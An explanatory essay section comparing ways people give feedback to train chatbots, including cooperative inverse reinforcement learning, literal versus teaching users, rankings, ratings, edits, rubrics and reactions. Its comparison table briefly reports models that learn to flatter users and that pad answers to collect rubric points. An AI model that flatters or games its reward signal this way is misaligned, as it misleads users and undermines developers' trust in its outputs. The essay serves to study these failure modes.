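A chatbot trained this way might reply to the traveller, "Would you like one sentence or a short summary?" But the training requires a result that software can check, and no answer key gives the right length for an answer about visas. Cook and colleagues say that more subjective tasks will need more nuanced reward models. Their simulated teachers also had fixed goals, but the traveller may see the one-sentence version and decide she wants the exceptions after all.

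### A move in a shared task

Asking takes up the traveller's time, so the chatbot also needs a way to decide whether a question is worth asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and the person's preferences $\theta$, which only the person knows.

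The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so no one has to set teaching and learning as separate goals. It also means the robot serves the person's preferences without adopting them. If the person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should help her get it but shouldn't seek coffee for itself.

Once the robot can learn nothing more, its best action is the one with the highest expected reward, given what it has learned. After the complaint, there is a 69% chance that the traveller wants a summary and a 31% chance that she wants one sentence. A summary therefore has an expected reward of $0.69 \times 2 + 0.31 \times 1 = 1.69$, compared with 0.93 for one sentence. If the chatbot asks which she wants and she answers truthfully, it can give her that version, for an expected reward of 2.31. The question is worth asking if being asked lowers her reward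 by less than 0.62.

The person can also act in order to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples gives her 1.02, but a robot that saw her do this would make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each gives her 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

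The traveller may be doing the same. She may have read all 600 words without much trouble and complained only to get shorter answers in future. A chatbot that treated her complaint as a rating of this answer would overestimate how much she disliked it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people guiding a robot around a grid. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned as much reward as possible. The researchers expect experienced users to teach this way too. However, the best pair of strategies requires the person and the robot to coordinate in advance, which the researchers call clearly infeasible in reality.

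*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made larger games solvable and relaxed the assumption that people act rationally. In the solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. These strategies were computed, so they don't show whether real people teach that way.

### When the assumed speaker is not the real one

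Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot misjudges whether someone is teaching it. A literal person acts on her own preferences, while a pedagogic one chooses actions that will inform the robot. Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person could take either route, but a pedagogic person would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching will therefore treat a walk along the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is off limits, which is too strong an inference if the person was just going somewhere.

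A chatbot could misread the traveller in the same way. If it assumes she chose the most useful thing to say, it may conclude that the answer's accuracy and tone were fine, when she may have stopped reading after the first paragraph.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other. Write $U(\text{person}, \text{robot})$ for the reward they share, with $L$ for literal and $P$ for pedagogic. A pedagogic robot is one that expects teaching. Then

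$$U(P,P) \ge U(P,L) \ge U(L,L) \ge U(L,P).$$

A pedagogic person does best with a pedagogic robot, and a literal person does best with a literal robot. Teaching a literal robot also works at least as well as not teaching it. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person, which in turn does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

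They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of safe and costly tiles. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who weren't teaching, as expected from the proof. Even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, though that difference was not statistically significant.

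One reason is that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot's. The participants must therefore have also departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately may not solve this. Milli and Dragan prove it with a small counterexample, which can be adapted to travellers. Suppose three travellers want a summary. One says "That is too long", and the other two ask for a summary directly. Six other travellers want one sentence. Two of them say "That is too long", and the other four ask for one sentence.

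A model with the correct frequencies predicts that a third of each group will say "That is too long." If it assumes that the groups are equally common, it gives each wish a probability of 50% after hearing the remark. A second model makes the same assumption but wrongly predicts that two-thirds of the one-sentence group will say it. It gives the wish for one sentence a probability of 67%, which is the true share among the three travellers who made the remark. The second model infers what people want more accurately, even though it predicts what they say less accurately, because its error happens to offset the wrong assumption about group sizes.

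These results seem to conflict with the mushroom experiment, in which the literal listener did worst. The best listener in that experiment did not assume a fixed horizon for the speaker, and Sumers and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk Milli and Dragan describe. But Milli and Dragan also tried a robot that allowed for a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour, and it did no better. The tasks also differed, since the guides chose messages with agreed meanings while the people in the grids could only show a route. A typed complaint is not chosen from an agreed set of messages, so a developer has reason to be cautious about inferring much beyond its literal meaning. If the chatbot shortens only the visa answer when the traveller wanted all its answers shorter, she can say so next time.

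### When people know the model is learning

People may behave differently once they know that a model is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In five studies, people changed their behaviour to teach an AI the routines they wanted it to learn. Those who thought they were training AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained it. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

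A developer who treated these choices as ordinary behaviour would overestimate how much people usually give up for fairness. The choices could still be useful for training, since they may show how people want an AI to act, but the developer would need to know whether they show that or how people usually behave. This is harder to check because people may not return to their usual behaviour when the training stops.

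The traveller, too, might complain about an answer she didn't mind, because she thinks most people prefer short ones. Or she might write "far too long" to make sure the complaint has an effect. The mushroom guides mostly didn't exaggerate, and often chose a true description when an inflated one would have earned the tourist more.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes people's intuitive responses to social norms from their deliberate attempts to maximise personal gain. If users complain for personal gain, their feedback may be a poor guide to what a shared model should do for everyone else.

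### Who does the interpreting

Chen and colleagues describe a process in which a practitioner interprets the feedback. If a doctor says that a model's report is too long, the practitioner can ask whether she means this report or all of them, and what she would cut. The practitioner might then add shorter reports to the training data, or penalise every word beyond 200. Another engineer can find the number 200 in the code and dispute it, but handling feedback this way is slow.

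With self-distillation, the language model itself interprets the complaint. The method can handle far more complaints than a practitioner could read, including ones that are hard to express as a formula. But nobody specifies the options the traveller had, how reliably she chose among them, or how many future answers she had in mind, so the model's earlier training determines how it treats all three.

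The developer can find out only by testing the updated model. It might write shorter answers to every question, or save words by dropping the warning that visa rules depend on nationality. A practitioner who was unsure could have asked the traveller which parts she needed. A chatbot trained to ask questions could ask her the same thing, and the developer could wait for her reply before using the complaint in training.

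## How the channels compare in cost, information, scope and who is heard

When a chatbot asks the traveller how long its answer should be, it takes a few seconds of her time and gets one clear reply. A developer who needs thousands of such signals has to decide whom to ask and in what form. The table compares the eight channels. An item in the table is one correction, ranking, click, comment, reply, edit, rubric or principle.

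| Channel and speaker | Extra effort per item | What the signal contains | How widely one item changes the model | Who or what translates it | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to a prediction model, from domain experts | A discussion with a practitioner | A named feature or rule, usually without a size | Every case with that feature | A practitioner | The expert has to guess a number the data can't supply |
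| Ranked answers, from paid labellers | One to seven minutes | Which answer is better | Slightly, across similar answers | A reward model or preference loss | Labellers miss errors in confident answers |
| Reaction buttons, from a few users | About a second | Liked or disliked | Slightly, across similar answers | A reward model | The model learns to flatter |
| Written criticism, from annotators or users | About three minutes for a short text | What is wrong, and sometimes a rule | One answer, or all those the rule seems to cover | A language model | The rule spreads too far or not far enough |
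| Replies in conversation, from users | None | A fault, often mixed with new requests | Slightly, across similar requests | A language model | One person's wish becomes everyone's default |
| Edits, from writers, translators and programmers | None | A better version, without the reason | Slightly, across similar drafts | A training loss | The model learns faults that people leave in |
| Rubrics, from clinicians | Writing and weighting about ten criteria | What an answer needs, and how much each part matters | Every answer to one question | An LLM judge | The model pads answers to collect points |
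| Principles, from the public | A vote or a sentence | A general aim | Any conversation | The organisers, then an LLM judge | The judge applies vague wording literally |

People click, reply and edit for their own reasons, so these three channels take almost no extra effort from them. The developer must later work out what a click was about or which part of a reply applies to other users. With rubrics and principles, people do more of the thinking in advance, and a single rubric item or principle can then determine a great many judgements. A mistake in one can affect all of those judgements, so a badly worded principle does more damage than a careless click.

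### How much a signal can tell a model

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary of it took 4 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took 1.5. One reading could serve three comparisons, so each comparison took about 2.3 minutes, including its share of the reading time.

A comparison also carries much less information than a written summary. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The paper puts a comparison at less than one bit and a summary at potentially thousands. Ranking more answers adds less information than the number of pairs suggests. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but at most $\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$ bits, because some preferences follow from others. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, we already know they prefer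 A to C.

Reactions carry less still. If a share $p$ of answers get a heart, the average information per answer is at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If users put hearts on 0.1% of answers, the reaction to each answer carries an average of 0.011 bits, so the reactions to about 88 answers hold as much information as one evenly balanced comparison. Most of that information comes from the rare hearts, because a missing heart is expected.

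These figures are upper limits and don't measure whether the information is useful. Many of the bits in a written summary only record which of several equally good words the writer chose. Yang points out that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate such trivial differences from serious errors, such as made-up facts. In the book project, reinforcement learning from comparisons did better than imitating the written summaries, and its advantage was clearer when the researchers accounted for human time.

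### Easy to give or easy to use

People find it easiest to say what bothers them in their own words, but a training algorithm can use a number or a corrected output more directly. Corrections are harder to give because, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the person has to imagine a better version and then demonstrate or describe it. A comparison only requires choosing between existing outputs. Yang suggests that experts may rank the options in the opposite order from lay users, preferring to adjust the model rather than comment on it, because they know which feedback is effective.

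Language models have made this trade-off less severe because they can turn a sentence into training data. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, written assessments were more useful than scores. When the reward model had learned only from the simulated expert's scores, the expert judged the stories to be getting worse within 200 training steps of every update. When it had learned from written assessments, the researchers could train for 500 steps or more between updates. Written assessments also worked as well without scores as with them. If this holds for human experts, a developer could let them write comments without giving scores.

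Stübinger and Grosch (2026) note in *Closing the AI-Loop*, a review of methods that keep people involved in training, that labels are especially costly in specialised fields with few experts. A common remedy is active learning, in which software picks the examples whose labels should improve the model most, often those the model is least sure about. Ye and Benton tried something similar when choosing which assessments to put in the reward model's prompt. They selected stories whose scores varied most between attempts, or stories on which the reward model and the expert disagreed most. Neither method worked better than picking stories at random.

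### Rating an answer or choosing between two

Few studies collect two kinds of feedback on the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) did this with two of the simplest kinds, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

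On 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods gave the same result 40.6% of the time and opposite winners 14.2% of the time. In the other 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% for ratings and choices scored the same way. The comparison is rough because the two figures involve different groupings of annotators, but it suggests that asking for ratings instead of choices caused little more disagreement than asking a different person.

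The form of the question made a larger difference in the results of training. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too little from people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged these against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

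| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing between two | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating each one | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

A developer who asked evaluators to choose would conclude that choices are much better training data than ratings, while one who asked for ratings would see almost no difference. The researchers say that each form of evaluation favours models trained on the same form of feedback, but the evidence is weaker for ratings, where the gap is only 0.7 points.

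### Marking passages and choosing a winner

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing the better of two answers with giving more detailed feedback. Four people read pairs of long answers based on a source document, marked the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for choosing alone. The difference was small probably because most of the work was reading and thinking about the answers.

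The annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which had written the answers, then fixed these passages one at a time, and each version formed a preference pair with the one before it. The researchers got 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers. They trained the same Llama model on different versions of the data, and people compared the results on new prompts.

| Training data | Elo score from human judgements |
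|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and first fix | 1525 |
| Original answer and fully revised answer | 1612 |
| Every step of the revision | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point gap between step-by-step revision and choices means that people would prefer the step-by-step model's answer about 73% of the time. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so its size is very uncertain. The step-by-step model still scored 1620 when its data was cut to 277 pairs, so the extra pairs were not the main reason for the gap.

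CH-Wang and colleagues did not test revisions made without the annotators' marks. In the research on users' replies, revisions made without the replies produced most of the improvement. Different annotators also seldom marked the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this variety as information about what people want, but a developer would still need to decide whose marks should change the model for everyone.

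### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, though it involved no people or language models. The researchers used ten simulated control and driving tasks, such as making a robot run or merging into traffic. Each task already had a reward, so software could use that reward and expert controllers to generate six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. The researchers trained a separate reward model on 10,000 items of each kind, then trained a new controller on each reward model.

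Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were better in a swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice for chatbots, had no general advantage. Descriptions were also less affected than most other kinds of feedback when researchers added errors to the feedback in a running task.

These descriptions were far more exact than anything a person would write. Software sorted the situations and actions in the data into 10,000 groups and supplied the average reward for each group. The traveller's "That is too long" describes one feature and gives no value. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

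They also found that a reward model could match the true reward closely and still train a poor controller, while a less accurate one sometimes trained a good controller. A developer who compares reward models by accuracy alone may therefore choose the wrong kind of feedback.

### A million messages

Clicks and replies take users little effort, so a developer may want to know how many usable signals each would provide. The calculation below takes the rate of heart clicks from Meta AI and the reply rate from WildChat's ChatGPT conversations. It gives only a rough idea of scale because no single product supplies both rates.

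| | Hearts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages with feedback | 1,000 | 265,100 |
| Feedback that software finds | 1,000 | about 95,400 |
| Feedback that applies to everyone | unknown | about 45,700 |

The third row assumes that software finds 36% of the feedback in replies, as GPT-4o-mini did in Liu and colleagues' tests. At the error rate in those tests, it would also flag about 61,000 messages that contain no feedback. The last row assumes that 47.9% of feedback applies to everyone, the share that Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept.

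Replies would yield about 46 times as many signals as hearts, and still more than four times as many if the estimate for replies were ten times too high. But hearts show what people enjoyed, while most replies with feedback ask for something different. Replies seldom contain praise, so a developer would learn little from them about what to leave alone.

### Who responds

People who give feedback are rarely a representative sample of a model's users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are happy with an answer and 100 are not. If 1% of the happy users press thumbs-up and 10% of the unhappy ones press thumbs-down, the developer gets nine positive ratings and ten negative ones. More than half the ratings are negative, although only a tenth of users are unhappy. The developer could correct for this by giving each positive rating ten times the weight of a negative one, but would need to know how often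 each group responds, and silent users leave no record of whether they were happy.

The ratings can still show a change in how many users are unhappy. If an update halves that number and people's rating habits stay the same, the developer should get about five negative ratings instead of ten. But an update can also change how readily people give ratings, as Meta's may have done by adding goodbyes.

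Replies and edits have a related bias, because heavy users produce more of them. A programmer who uses a coding tool all day supplies hundreds, while someone who tries it once and gives up may supply none, even though their reason for giving up might be more useful to know. A developer can limit how much data comes from each user, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that variety helps.

A developer who pays people for feedback can choose whom to ask and get an answer from each of them, but those people have to guess what users need. For example, a clinician writing a rubric knows more about fever than a worried parent does but less about which sentence in the model's answer was confusing, so a developer who wants both kinds of knowledge has to ask both people.

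Some people affected by a model have no channel for giving feedback. A defendant doesn't rate the risk score that a judge reads, and a patient with asthma doesn't see the curve that a doctor corrects. Their interests influence the model only if a lawyer or doctor thinks of them. Public consultation can reach such people if it doesn't screen out those who pay little attention to AI. The US consultation on Anthropic's constitution did screen them out.

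### Knowing that a chat may train a model

Paid labellers, clinicians, participants in a public vote and WildChat's users all agreed to supply data. Someone who types "no, shorter" into an ordinary chatbot may think of it only as a reply. The provider's terms and the account's settings determine whether the company may also train on it. These can differ between products and can change after a user signs up.

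Letting users opt out of sharing their chats affects the data as well as users' rights, because people with the most confidential work have the most reason to opt out. If many lawyers opt out because their chats contain clients' secrets, the provider loses feedback from the users best able to notice false statements about the law, and has to pay other lawyers to look for those errors.

Experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that clearly telling people how their messages will be used can also change what they say. This is a reason for developers to record what users had been told when they gave feedback. Users still need to be told, because they can't decide whether to allow a second use of their messages if they don't know about it.

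### Matching the channel to the fault

A direct correction is best when an expert can name the cause of a fault, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, because a practitioner can check how the correction affects everyone with that feature. Comparisons and edits are more suitable for faults of tone or style, which are easier to recognise than to define. The developer needs an expert's rubric for a missing warning that lay users wouldn't notice. A remark or reply is the best way for a user to express personal taste, provided the resulting change applies only to that user. Public principles, or public judgements on particular answers, are suited to questions about what a chatbot should do when people's values conflict.

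Reactions are most useful for alerting developers to a possible problem. A developer who sees a sudden rise in thumbs-downs can then ask people what went wrong. None of the eight channels is good at catching harm that appears months later, such as a security hole in code that a programmer kept.

Faults usually occur together, so developers often combine channels. Earlier examples include InstructGPT, which used written answers and rankings, and Scheurer and colleagues' work on summaries, which used criticism and comparisons. But combining signals can go wrong, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of their six reward models. In one running task, this matched the best single kind of feedback, but in a walking task it did no better than the six models did individually on average.

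Misra and colleagues tested a more cautious way to combine methods. They kept all three of the models they had trained on users' edits, and for each new request an algorithm picked the one with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the total editing that the model's drafts have needed so far, $N$ is the number of those drafts, $t$ is the number of requests to date, and $\alpha$ sets how willing the algorithm is to experiment. The first term favours models whose drafts need little editing. The second favours models that have had few chances.

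The researchers compared methods by how far each fell behind the best one in its worst test, measured on their scale of editing per word. The gap was 0.58 for training on edited texts alone, 0.87 for training on pairs alone, and only 0.16 each for the combined loss and the selection algorithm. The selection algorithm was rarely the best method in any one test because it used some requests to try weaker models. The results were similar when a different language model simulated the user, but no real users took part.
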